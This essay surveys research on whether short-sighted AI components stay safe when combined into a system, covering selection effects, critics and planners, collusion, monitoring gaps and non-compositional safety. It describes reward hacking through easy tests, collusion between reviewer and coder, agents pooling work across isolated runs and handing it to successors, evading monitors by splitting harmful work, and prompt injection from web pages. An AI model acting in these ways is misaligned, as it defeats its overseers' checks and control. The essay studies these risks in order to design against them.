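Suppose a developer builds a system from a test-writer, a coder and a reviewer, trains each of them with a discount factor of 0, and has a competent overseer judge every step. The argument that the three are safe together rests on three premises:

- No component has an incentive to affect anything after its own step.
- Nothing else in the system optimises over later steps.
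- Components affect one another only through outputs that the overseer judges.

If all of these conditions hold, nothing in the system selects for undesired long plans, such as writing easy tests and then passing them with poor code. Such a plan could still occur by accident, and the argument does not rule out flattery or other single-step hacks.

Even a component with a discount factor of 0 may have picked up long-term aims in earlier training. A defender of the argument can reply that such a component has little opportunity to act on them, because its own step is short, the overseer sees the output, and other components take the steps that follow. This reply is good as long as the other components don't share those aims and nothing else in the system rewards them.

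### Selecting among short-sighted learners

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learners with a discount factor of 0 stay short-sighted when another process selects among them. Each learner played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, which it could not see. Its reward was:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
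|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more now but reduces the next step's reward by 1. A learner that always defects therefore gets −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The designers wanted the learner to defect, because cooperating means giving up reward now for more reward later.

With ordinary training and a discount factor of 0, the learners almost always ended up defecting. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners at once. After each interval, it replaced the lowest-scoring 20% with copies of the highest-scoring 20% and randomly changed the learning rates. The reward table and the discount factor stayed the same, but large populations now often learned to cooperate.

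Populations ranged from 10 to 1,000 learners. Cooperation took hold when populations were large and selection was frequent. A large population is more likely to contain a few unusual learners that cooperate, and frequent selection gives the process more chances to copy them.

Selection looked only at rewards from the last step of each interval, not at totals over time. That was enough to favor cooperators because a learner's reward depends on its previous move, and a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated then too. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that always cooperate until one switches to defecting. If selection runs after every step and there is no other training, the defector earns 0.5 at first, and selection replaces one of the others with a copy of it. By the third step both defectors are earning −0.5 while the cooperators earn 0, and selection starts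 to remove the defectors. After five rounds all the learners are cooperators again.

To separate this effect from that of a longer horizon, the researchers tried an outer loop that maximised total reward over the interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step. So an outer loop can undo myopia by counting later rewards, or by favouring learners whose past moves left them in a good position.

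The second effect doesn't always need an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues also tested *Q-learning*, in which a learner estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it. With a discount factor of 0 and no selection, 10 of 30 runs mostly cooperated. When these learners cooperated, they had usually cooperated just before as well, so they overestimated the value of cooperating. The learners always defected unless the researchers started them off in a particular way. Still, the result shows that a discount factor of 0 can fail to produce short-sighted behaviour even in a learner far too simple to reason about copies of itself.

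In the button game from *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing the button earns 1 now and costs 10 in the next episode, so selecting agents by their total reward over many episodes strongly favours those that refrain. Over ten episodes, an agent that always presses gets 10 − 90 = −80, and one that always refrains gets 0. Suppose 5 agents out of 100 refrain, perhaps because their training isn't finished. If the developer replaces the worst 20 with copies of the best 20 after every ten episodes, the number that refrain goes from 5 to 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Training between the rounds pushes agents back towards pressing, so the result depends on whether selection or training works faster.

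Krueger and colleagues call the incentive in such cases *hidden*. A discount factor of 0 keeps the learner from responding to the later reward, but that reward still exists, and a change to the training process can make the learner respond to it.

### Rotating the learners

The proposed remedy is *context swapping*, in which the developer runs several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. Cooperating still lowers the learner's reward by 0.5, but the benefit of 1 now goes to whichever learner arrives next, so defectors score higher than cooperators and selection favours them.

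This brought cooperation down almost to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was populations of ten with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With Q-learning, swapping kept cooperation from becoming the majority choice in any run.

Swapping failed in a more realistic test. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site where showing people an article increased their interest in its topic, and people came back more often when they liked what they saw. Recommenders selected for accuracy became accurate sooner, but they also changed users' interests faster and further. A recommender can predict clicks better by learning what people like or by making people more predictable. Among recommenders with over 60% accuracy, those that had gone through selection caused more change than equally accurate ones that hadn't. Swapping recommenders between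 copies of the site didn't noticeably reduce this effect. The copies had become so different that the best recommendations for one were no longer the best for another.

Real projects differ at least as much as those sites did. Swapping also relies on the learners being rivals. If a developer uses one model for every job and decides whether to keep it, the next learner is the same model, and the benefit stays with it. Swapping removes credit for good long-term effects as well as bad ones, so a test-writer whose thorough tests save a later coder a week of work would get no more credit than a careless one.

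### Outer loops outside training

Population-based training is easy to recognise as an outer loop, and a developer could choose not to use it. Other outer loops are harder to avoid. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers and users discard and replace AI agents according to how well they perform after release. It also mentions evolution-like methods for improving a model's prompts. Both can happen without changing the model's weights.

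Suppose a developer uses an automated search to choose the test-writer's instructions, keeping those that lead to the highest project scores. If easy tests raise a project's score from 0.7 to 1, the search will tend to find instructions that produce easy tests, perhaps a harmless-sounding one such as "keep the test suite short and quick". The test-writer is not optimizing for the final score and may follow the instruction perfectly.

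One reply is that this kind of selection is much weaker than training. Choosing the best of 16 versions can determine at most four yes-or-no features of a component, whereas training adjusts billions of numbers. This is reassuring when a company chooses a new model twice a year, but less so when an automatic search chooses among 16 prompts every night. Each night's choice builds on the last, so the search could determine up to 120 such features in a month.

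The effect of selection also depends on the starting model. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which language models repeatedly chose between helping the group and keeping resources for themselves, and each new generation could inherit successful strategies. Under the same selection process, groups of Claude models cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout, groups of GPT-4 models started at around 70% and declined, and groups of Gemini models were often below 60%. A developer therefore can't predict the effect of selection from the scoring rule alone.

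A better reply is that the developer can decide what the outer loop measures. The developer could select test-writers by how their projects do on independent, thorough tests, which removes the advantage of writing easy tests, or by the overseer's step-by-step approval, which ignores the project's result altogether. The first option is safe only if the independent tests catch whatever the components could exploit. The second gives up information that the developer badly wants, since outer loops also produce useful foresight. Baum and Durdanovic's Hayek system, for example, learned to value positions correctly because programs that overpaid went bankrupt.

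Memory lets work continue after a component has finished. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents the company had meant to keep isolated used shared storage to pool work across separate runs. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), one agent running out of computing budget handed its work to a successor with more. Even with myopic components, a system that keeps the notes from successful projects and deletes the rest is selecting notes by long-term results. A note recommending easy tests could therefore remain in memory even if no component had a reason to preserve it.

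### Critics and planners

Two components can also produce long-range optimisation by design. Hammond and colleagues give the example of *actor-critic* learning, a standard method in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts future reward. The actor can be entirely myopic and the critic only predicts, but together they can learn long-term plans.

Suppose the coding agent's actor happens to disable the test over two steps and collects the reward of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the critic learns that having the test half disabled is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The next time the actor can take the first step, its score for that step is 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The actor still maximizes only its present score, but that score now includes the discounted reward for completing the hack.

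MONA's overseer avoids this because it doesn't learn from the results of the agent's actions. If a developer trains an automatic overseer on the system's finished projects to save people's time, the overseer becomes a critic.

A planner raises a similar problem if training rewards it for finished projects, because it then has an incentive to find long plans, however short-sighted the components that carry them out. It could tell the test-writer to cover only the most common cases, citing the deadline, and tell the coder to make sure every test passes. Both orders are reasonable, and each component can follow its order without being told why the planner chose it.

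The developer could also train the planner myopically, with the overseer approving each plan before work starts. The planner's reward then wouldn't depend on how the project turns out. But a whole plan is a lot to judge in one step, while a single order, like a single mouse click, doesn't show what it will lead to. For most projects, the full written plan is probably easier to judge, and people can at least return to it when something unexpected happens.

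### Channels that nobody judges

An overseer who reads every message between components can still miss much of how they affect one another, because they may also share folders, databases, calendars or a limited budget. For example, a coding component might save a settings file that makes later tests skip the difficult cases. If the overseer judges only the code, the file affects the result without anyone having approved it.

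Judging a component's output isn't enough to prevent hacking if the judgement depends on what another component does with that output. Hacking returned when Farquhar and colleagues scored a summary by the decision a frozen partner made with it.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) distinguishes between what a monitor can work out and what it can see. When one agent runs every piece of a dangerous program, its monitor has all the information but may still fail to recognise the danger. If the pieces are spread across different agents, each agent's monitor sees only one. Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that people can split harmful work into pieces that each look harmless.

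A single monitor that reads everything would solve the visibility problem. This is feasible when one company runs the whole system, although the monitor must still understand how thousands of steps fit together. It is much harder when the agents belong to different companies, which have reasons to keep their data private.

Harm can also spread through approved channels. Hammond and colleagues describe research by Gu and colleagues in which one malicious image could spread among up to a million agents through their ordinary interactions. The number of rounds needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. If the number of affected agents doubles each round, 20 rounds are enough to reach a million. A test of one agent might show only that it occasionally passes on a bad image, which would seem like a minor fault.

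### Copies and collusion

Copies of one model can share blind spots that no check on their messages would reveal. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of serious flaws. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same flaw 0.1% of the time. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, that rises to about 5%, or 50 times as often.

Anderson, who wrote about the 2026 incidents for the Cooperative AI Foundation, therefore recommends monitors from a different model family. Agents in the same company often see the same code and documents, so a single misleading file could affect many of them. Using different models should reduce this shared vulnerability but may not remove it. Hammond and colleagues observe that few companies can afford to build leading models, and that the training data for these models overlap heavily.

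Collusion is a more direct threat, since many safety methods rely on one component checking another. A reviewer might pass a coder's bad work in return for a later favour. Myopia helps most here. Suppose two players with discount factor γ repeat a prisoner's dilemma and agree to cooperate until one of them cheats. Keeping the agreement gives a player 1 per round, or 1/(1 − γ) in total, while cheating gives 2 once and nothing afterwards, so keeping it is at least as good as cheating only if γ is at least 0.5. A reviewer with a discount factor of 0 therefore has no reason to pass bad work for a later favour.

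That argument covers bargains between selfish components, but not copies that cooperate because they expect to make the same choice, or components that get the same reward for the same result. If the reviewer's reward rises whenever a project passes, the reviewer gains immediately by helping the coder cheat.

Components may also cooperate out of habit. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training models to work under a coordinating agent made them more likely to defer to other agents. A model with that habit might follow a bad suggestion from another component even if it gains nothing by doing so. Anderson warns that adding another AI model to penalise collusion could teach the components to hide it if collusion still leads to high reward.

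Economists address collusion by changing incentives, so a developer could reward the reviewer for each real fault it finds and never for the project's success. Drexler has argued that restrictions on communication, training data and objectives would make collusion fairly easy to avoid. Hammond and colleagues found very few studies of whether such measures work.

### What bounded parts make easier

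None of this makes one large, far-sighted agent safer than a system of small parts. Hyland and colleagues argue that limited components give developers several practical advantages.

When something goes wrong, developers can look for the responsible part by replacing one component at a time and running the job again. If the fault disappears when they replace the test-writer, they know the test-writer contributes to it, and they can repair or replace that component and leave the rest alone. Faults are hard to trace like this in a single huge network. The method works best when the fault is in one place. If the test-writer and coder cause it only in combination, replacing either one makes it disappear, and it may be unclear which to change.

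Developers can also limit what each component can access. Hyland and colleagues advise against giving one agent private data, untrusted web pages and unrestricted communication with the outside world all three together. A malicious web page could instruct such an agent to send the data to a stranger, but removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

Splitting these permissions among three agents helps only if the connections between the agents are restricted too. If the agent that reads web pages can pass instructions to the one with private data, and that agent can pass its reply to the one that sends email, the system as a whole has all three permissions again. The web-reading agent might instead be limited to sending the agent with private data a fixed form, such as a date and a price. Hyland and colleagues recommend narrow interfaces like this, along with records of where each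 piece of information came from.

They accept that such a system will get less general ability from the same amount of computing, and they don't claim it is better for every job.

### Why separate checks prove so little

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formalizes the problem with permissions. Its model contains a set of abilities and a list of rules for which abilities together produce a new one. Suppose abilities A and B together produce forbidden ability F, but neither does so alone. An agent with only A is safe, and so is an agent with only B, but the two agents together can reach F.

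Spera says this counterexample is deliberately minimal, and that security engineers have known about similar combinations for decades. It matters because some safety checks treat each ability as leading to the next by itself, so they can't represent a danger that requires two abilities at once. Spera found that 42.6% of 900 records of AI systems using several tools contained a step that needed more than one earlier result. Such combinations are therefore common in ordinary work, though the figure doesn't show that dangerous ones are common.

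The same model also supports limiting access. If a set of abilities is safe, removing one never makes it unsafe. And if the developer knows all the rules, a computer can quickly work out everything a proposed combination could reach. But writing down the rules for AI models is difficult, because people often discover their abilities only after release. The model also leaves out abilities that prevent harm, such as monitoring, and removing those can make a system less safe.

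*Pandora's Toolbox* makes a related argument against approving agents one by one. An analogy is two keys and two locks, where each key opens only the lock with the same number and the danger is a lock opening. Key 1 with lock 2 is harmless, and so is key 2 with lock 1. An approved list that allows both pairs must include all four items, so it also allows key 1 with lock 1. No list of individual items can allow every harmless pair while excluding the dangerous ones.

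These results concern what a system can do, whereas the argument for myopic components concerns what it has an incentive to do. That argument could therefore still hold for a system capable of harm.

Incentives can fail to carry over as well. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, studied agents that can act, switch themselves off, or wait for a person to allow or stop the action. An agent that is unsure whether its action would help has a reason to wait, because the person knows more. If it expects the action to be worth μ, with an uncertainty (standard deviation) of σ, it prefers waiting when

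|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

where β measures how prone the person is to error. With μ at 1, σ at 2 and β at 1, the limit is 2, so the agent waits.

Now suppose there are two such agents, and their actions together are worth 3 more than the sum of their separate values. If each expects the other to act, its own action adds 4 on average instead of 1. That is above the limit, so both act without asking, though each would have waited alone. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if the values simply add up, agents that each wait when alone also wait as a group. They found that this result fails in several cases where the values don't simply add up.

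Tests and code are worth more together than separately, so a real project could easily be such a case. But the agents in this model care about the outcome, unlike a component whose only goal is approval for its present step. The result shows that willingness to accept human control can disappear in a group. That is a reason for caution about safety properties in general, but it doesn't refute the case for myopia.

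Hammond and colleagues go further and say that even capable agents with very similar goals, each faithful to its own user, can produce disastrous results together. In 2025 they knew of no example of advanced AI agents forming a collective with dangerous goals of its own. Anderson thinks the incidents of 2026 confirm several of their warnings, and concludes that safety is often *non-compositional*, meaning that a group can lack safety properties its members have.

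The incidents show that a group can make bad behaviour worse, but they don't test whether well-behaved myopic parts stay well behaved together. Anderson acknowledges that agents probably wouldn't have found the hidden message board at OpenAI unless they had already been looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also turned off some monitoring and weakened the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests. Nobody has reported training these models to be myopic, either.

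### What a proof would have to assume

Correct parts can make a faulty whole in ordinary software too, and engineers have a method for dealing with it called *assume-guarantee reasoning*. They write a contract for each part, which states what its output will be like as long as its input meets certain conditions. Suppose one program puts any list of names in alphabetical order, and another finds a name quickly if the list is already in order. The first program's guarantee is the second one's assumption, so together they can find a name in any list. In symbols, if the first part turns A into B and the second turns B into C,

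A → B and B → C, so A → C

If nobody had stated that the search program needs an ordered list, it could pass every test on ordered lists and then fail when someone used it on an unordered one.

A safety proof needs more care when the parts send work back and forth. A coder may be reliable only if the reviewer's comments are accurate, and those comments may be accurate only if the coder's explanations are honest. To avoid a circular argument, the proof has to show that both start out right, and that each stays right for one more step whenever the other has been right so far.

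This kind of proof is compatible with Spera's counterexample. Agents with abilities A and B can each satisfy a contract that doesn't mention F. But a proof that the system never reaches F would fail, and the failure would reveal the missing condition. Spera notes that assume-guarantee methods check a fixed combination against a property stated in advance, whereas AI agents can acquire new tools as they work.

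For a system of myopic components, the proof would need at least the following:

- **A precise property.** "No undesired long plan" is too vague to prove. "No component can change the tests after the coder has started" is precise enough, but it covers only one hack.
- **Guarantees that hold for every allowed input.** To keep the total chance of a failure below 1% over 1,000 steps, without assuming that failures are independent, each step must fail less than once in 100,000 tries. Showing this by testing takes about 300,000 tests in a row without a failure. Even then, the inputs in use must resemble those in the tests, and training could lead other components to produce unusual ones.
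- **A complete list of channels.** It has to include shared files, memory and anything else that one component can change and another can read.
- **Contracts for the planner and the overseer.** If the overseer approves a harmful step, the proof no longer applies, however well the other components behave.
- **Control over changes.** Whenever the developer replaces a component, edits a prompt or adds a tool, someone has to check that the contracts still hold.

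A proof about incentives could extend the kind of diagram in Farquhar and colleagues' theorem to the whole system. The diagram would have to include each component's reward in training and everything that affects whether the component survives, such as the developer's decision to keep it. The proof would then need to show that no path runs from a component's action, through later steps, to its reward or survival.

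Carrying the safety of the parts over to the whole seems feasible for a system that stays fixed for a month, with contracts on the few connections that matter most. It is much harder for a system that keeps improving from its own results. If a developer keeps the test-writers whose projects succeed, their tests influence whether they are kept, through the effect on the finished projects.
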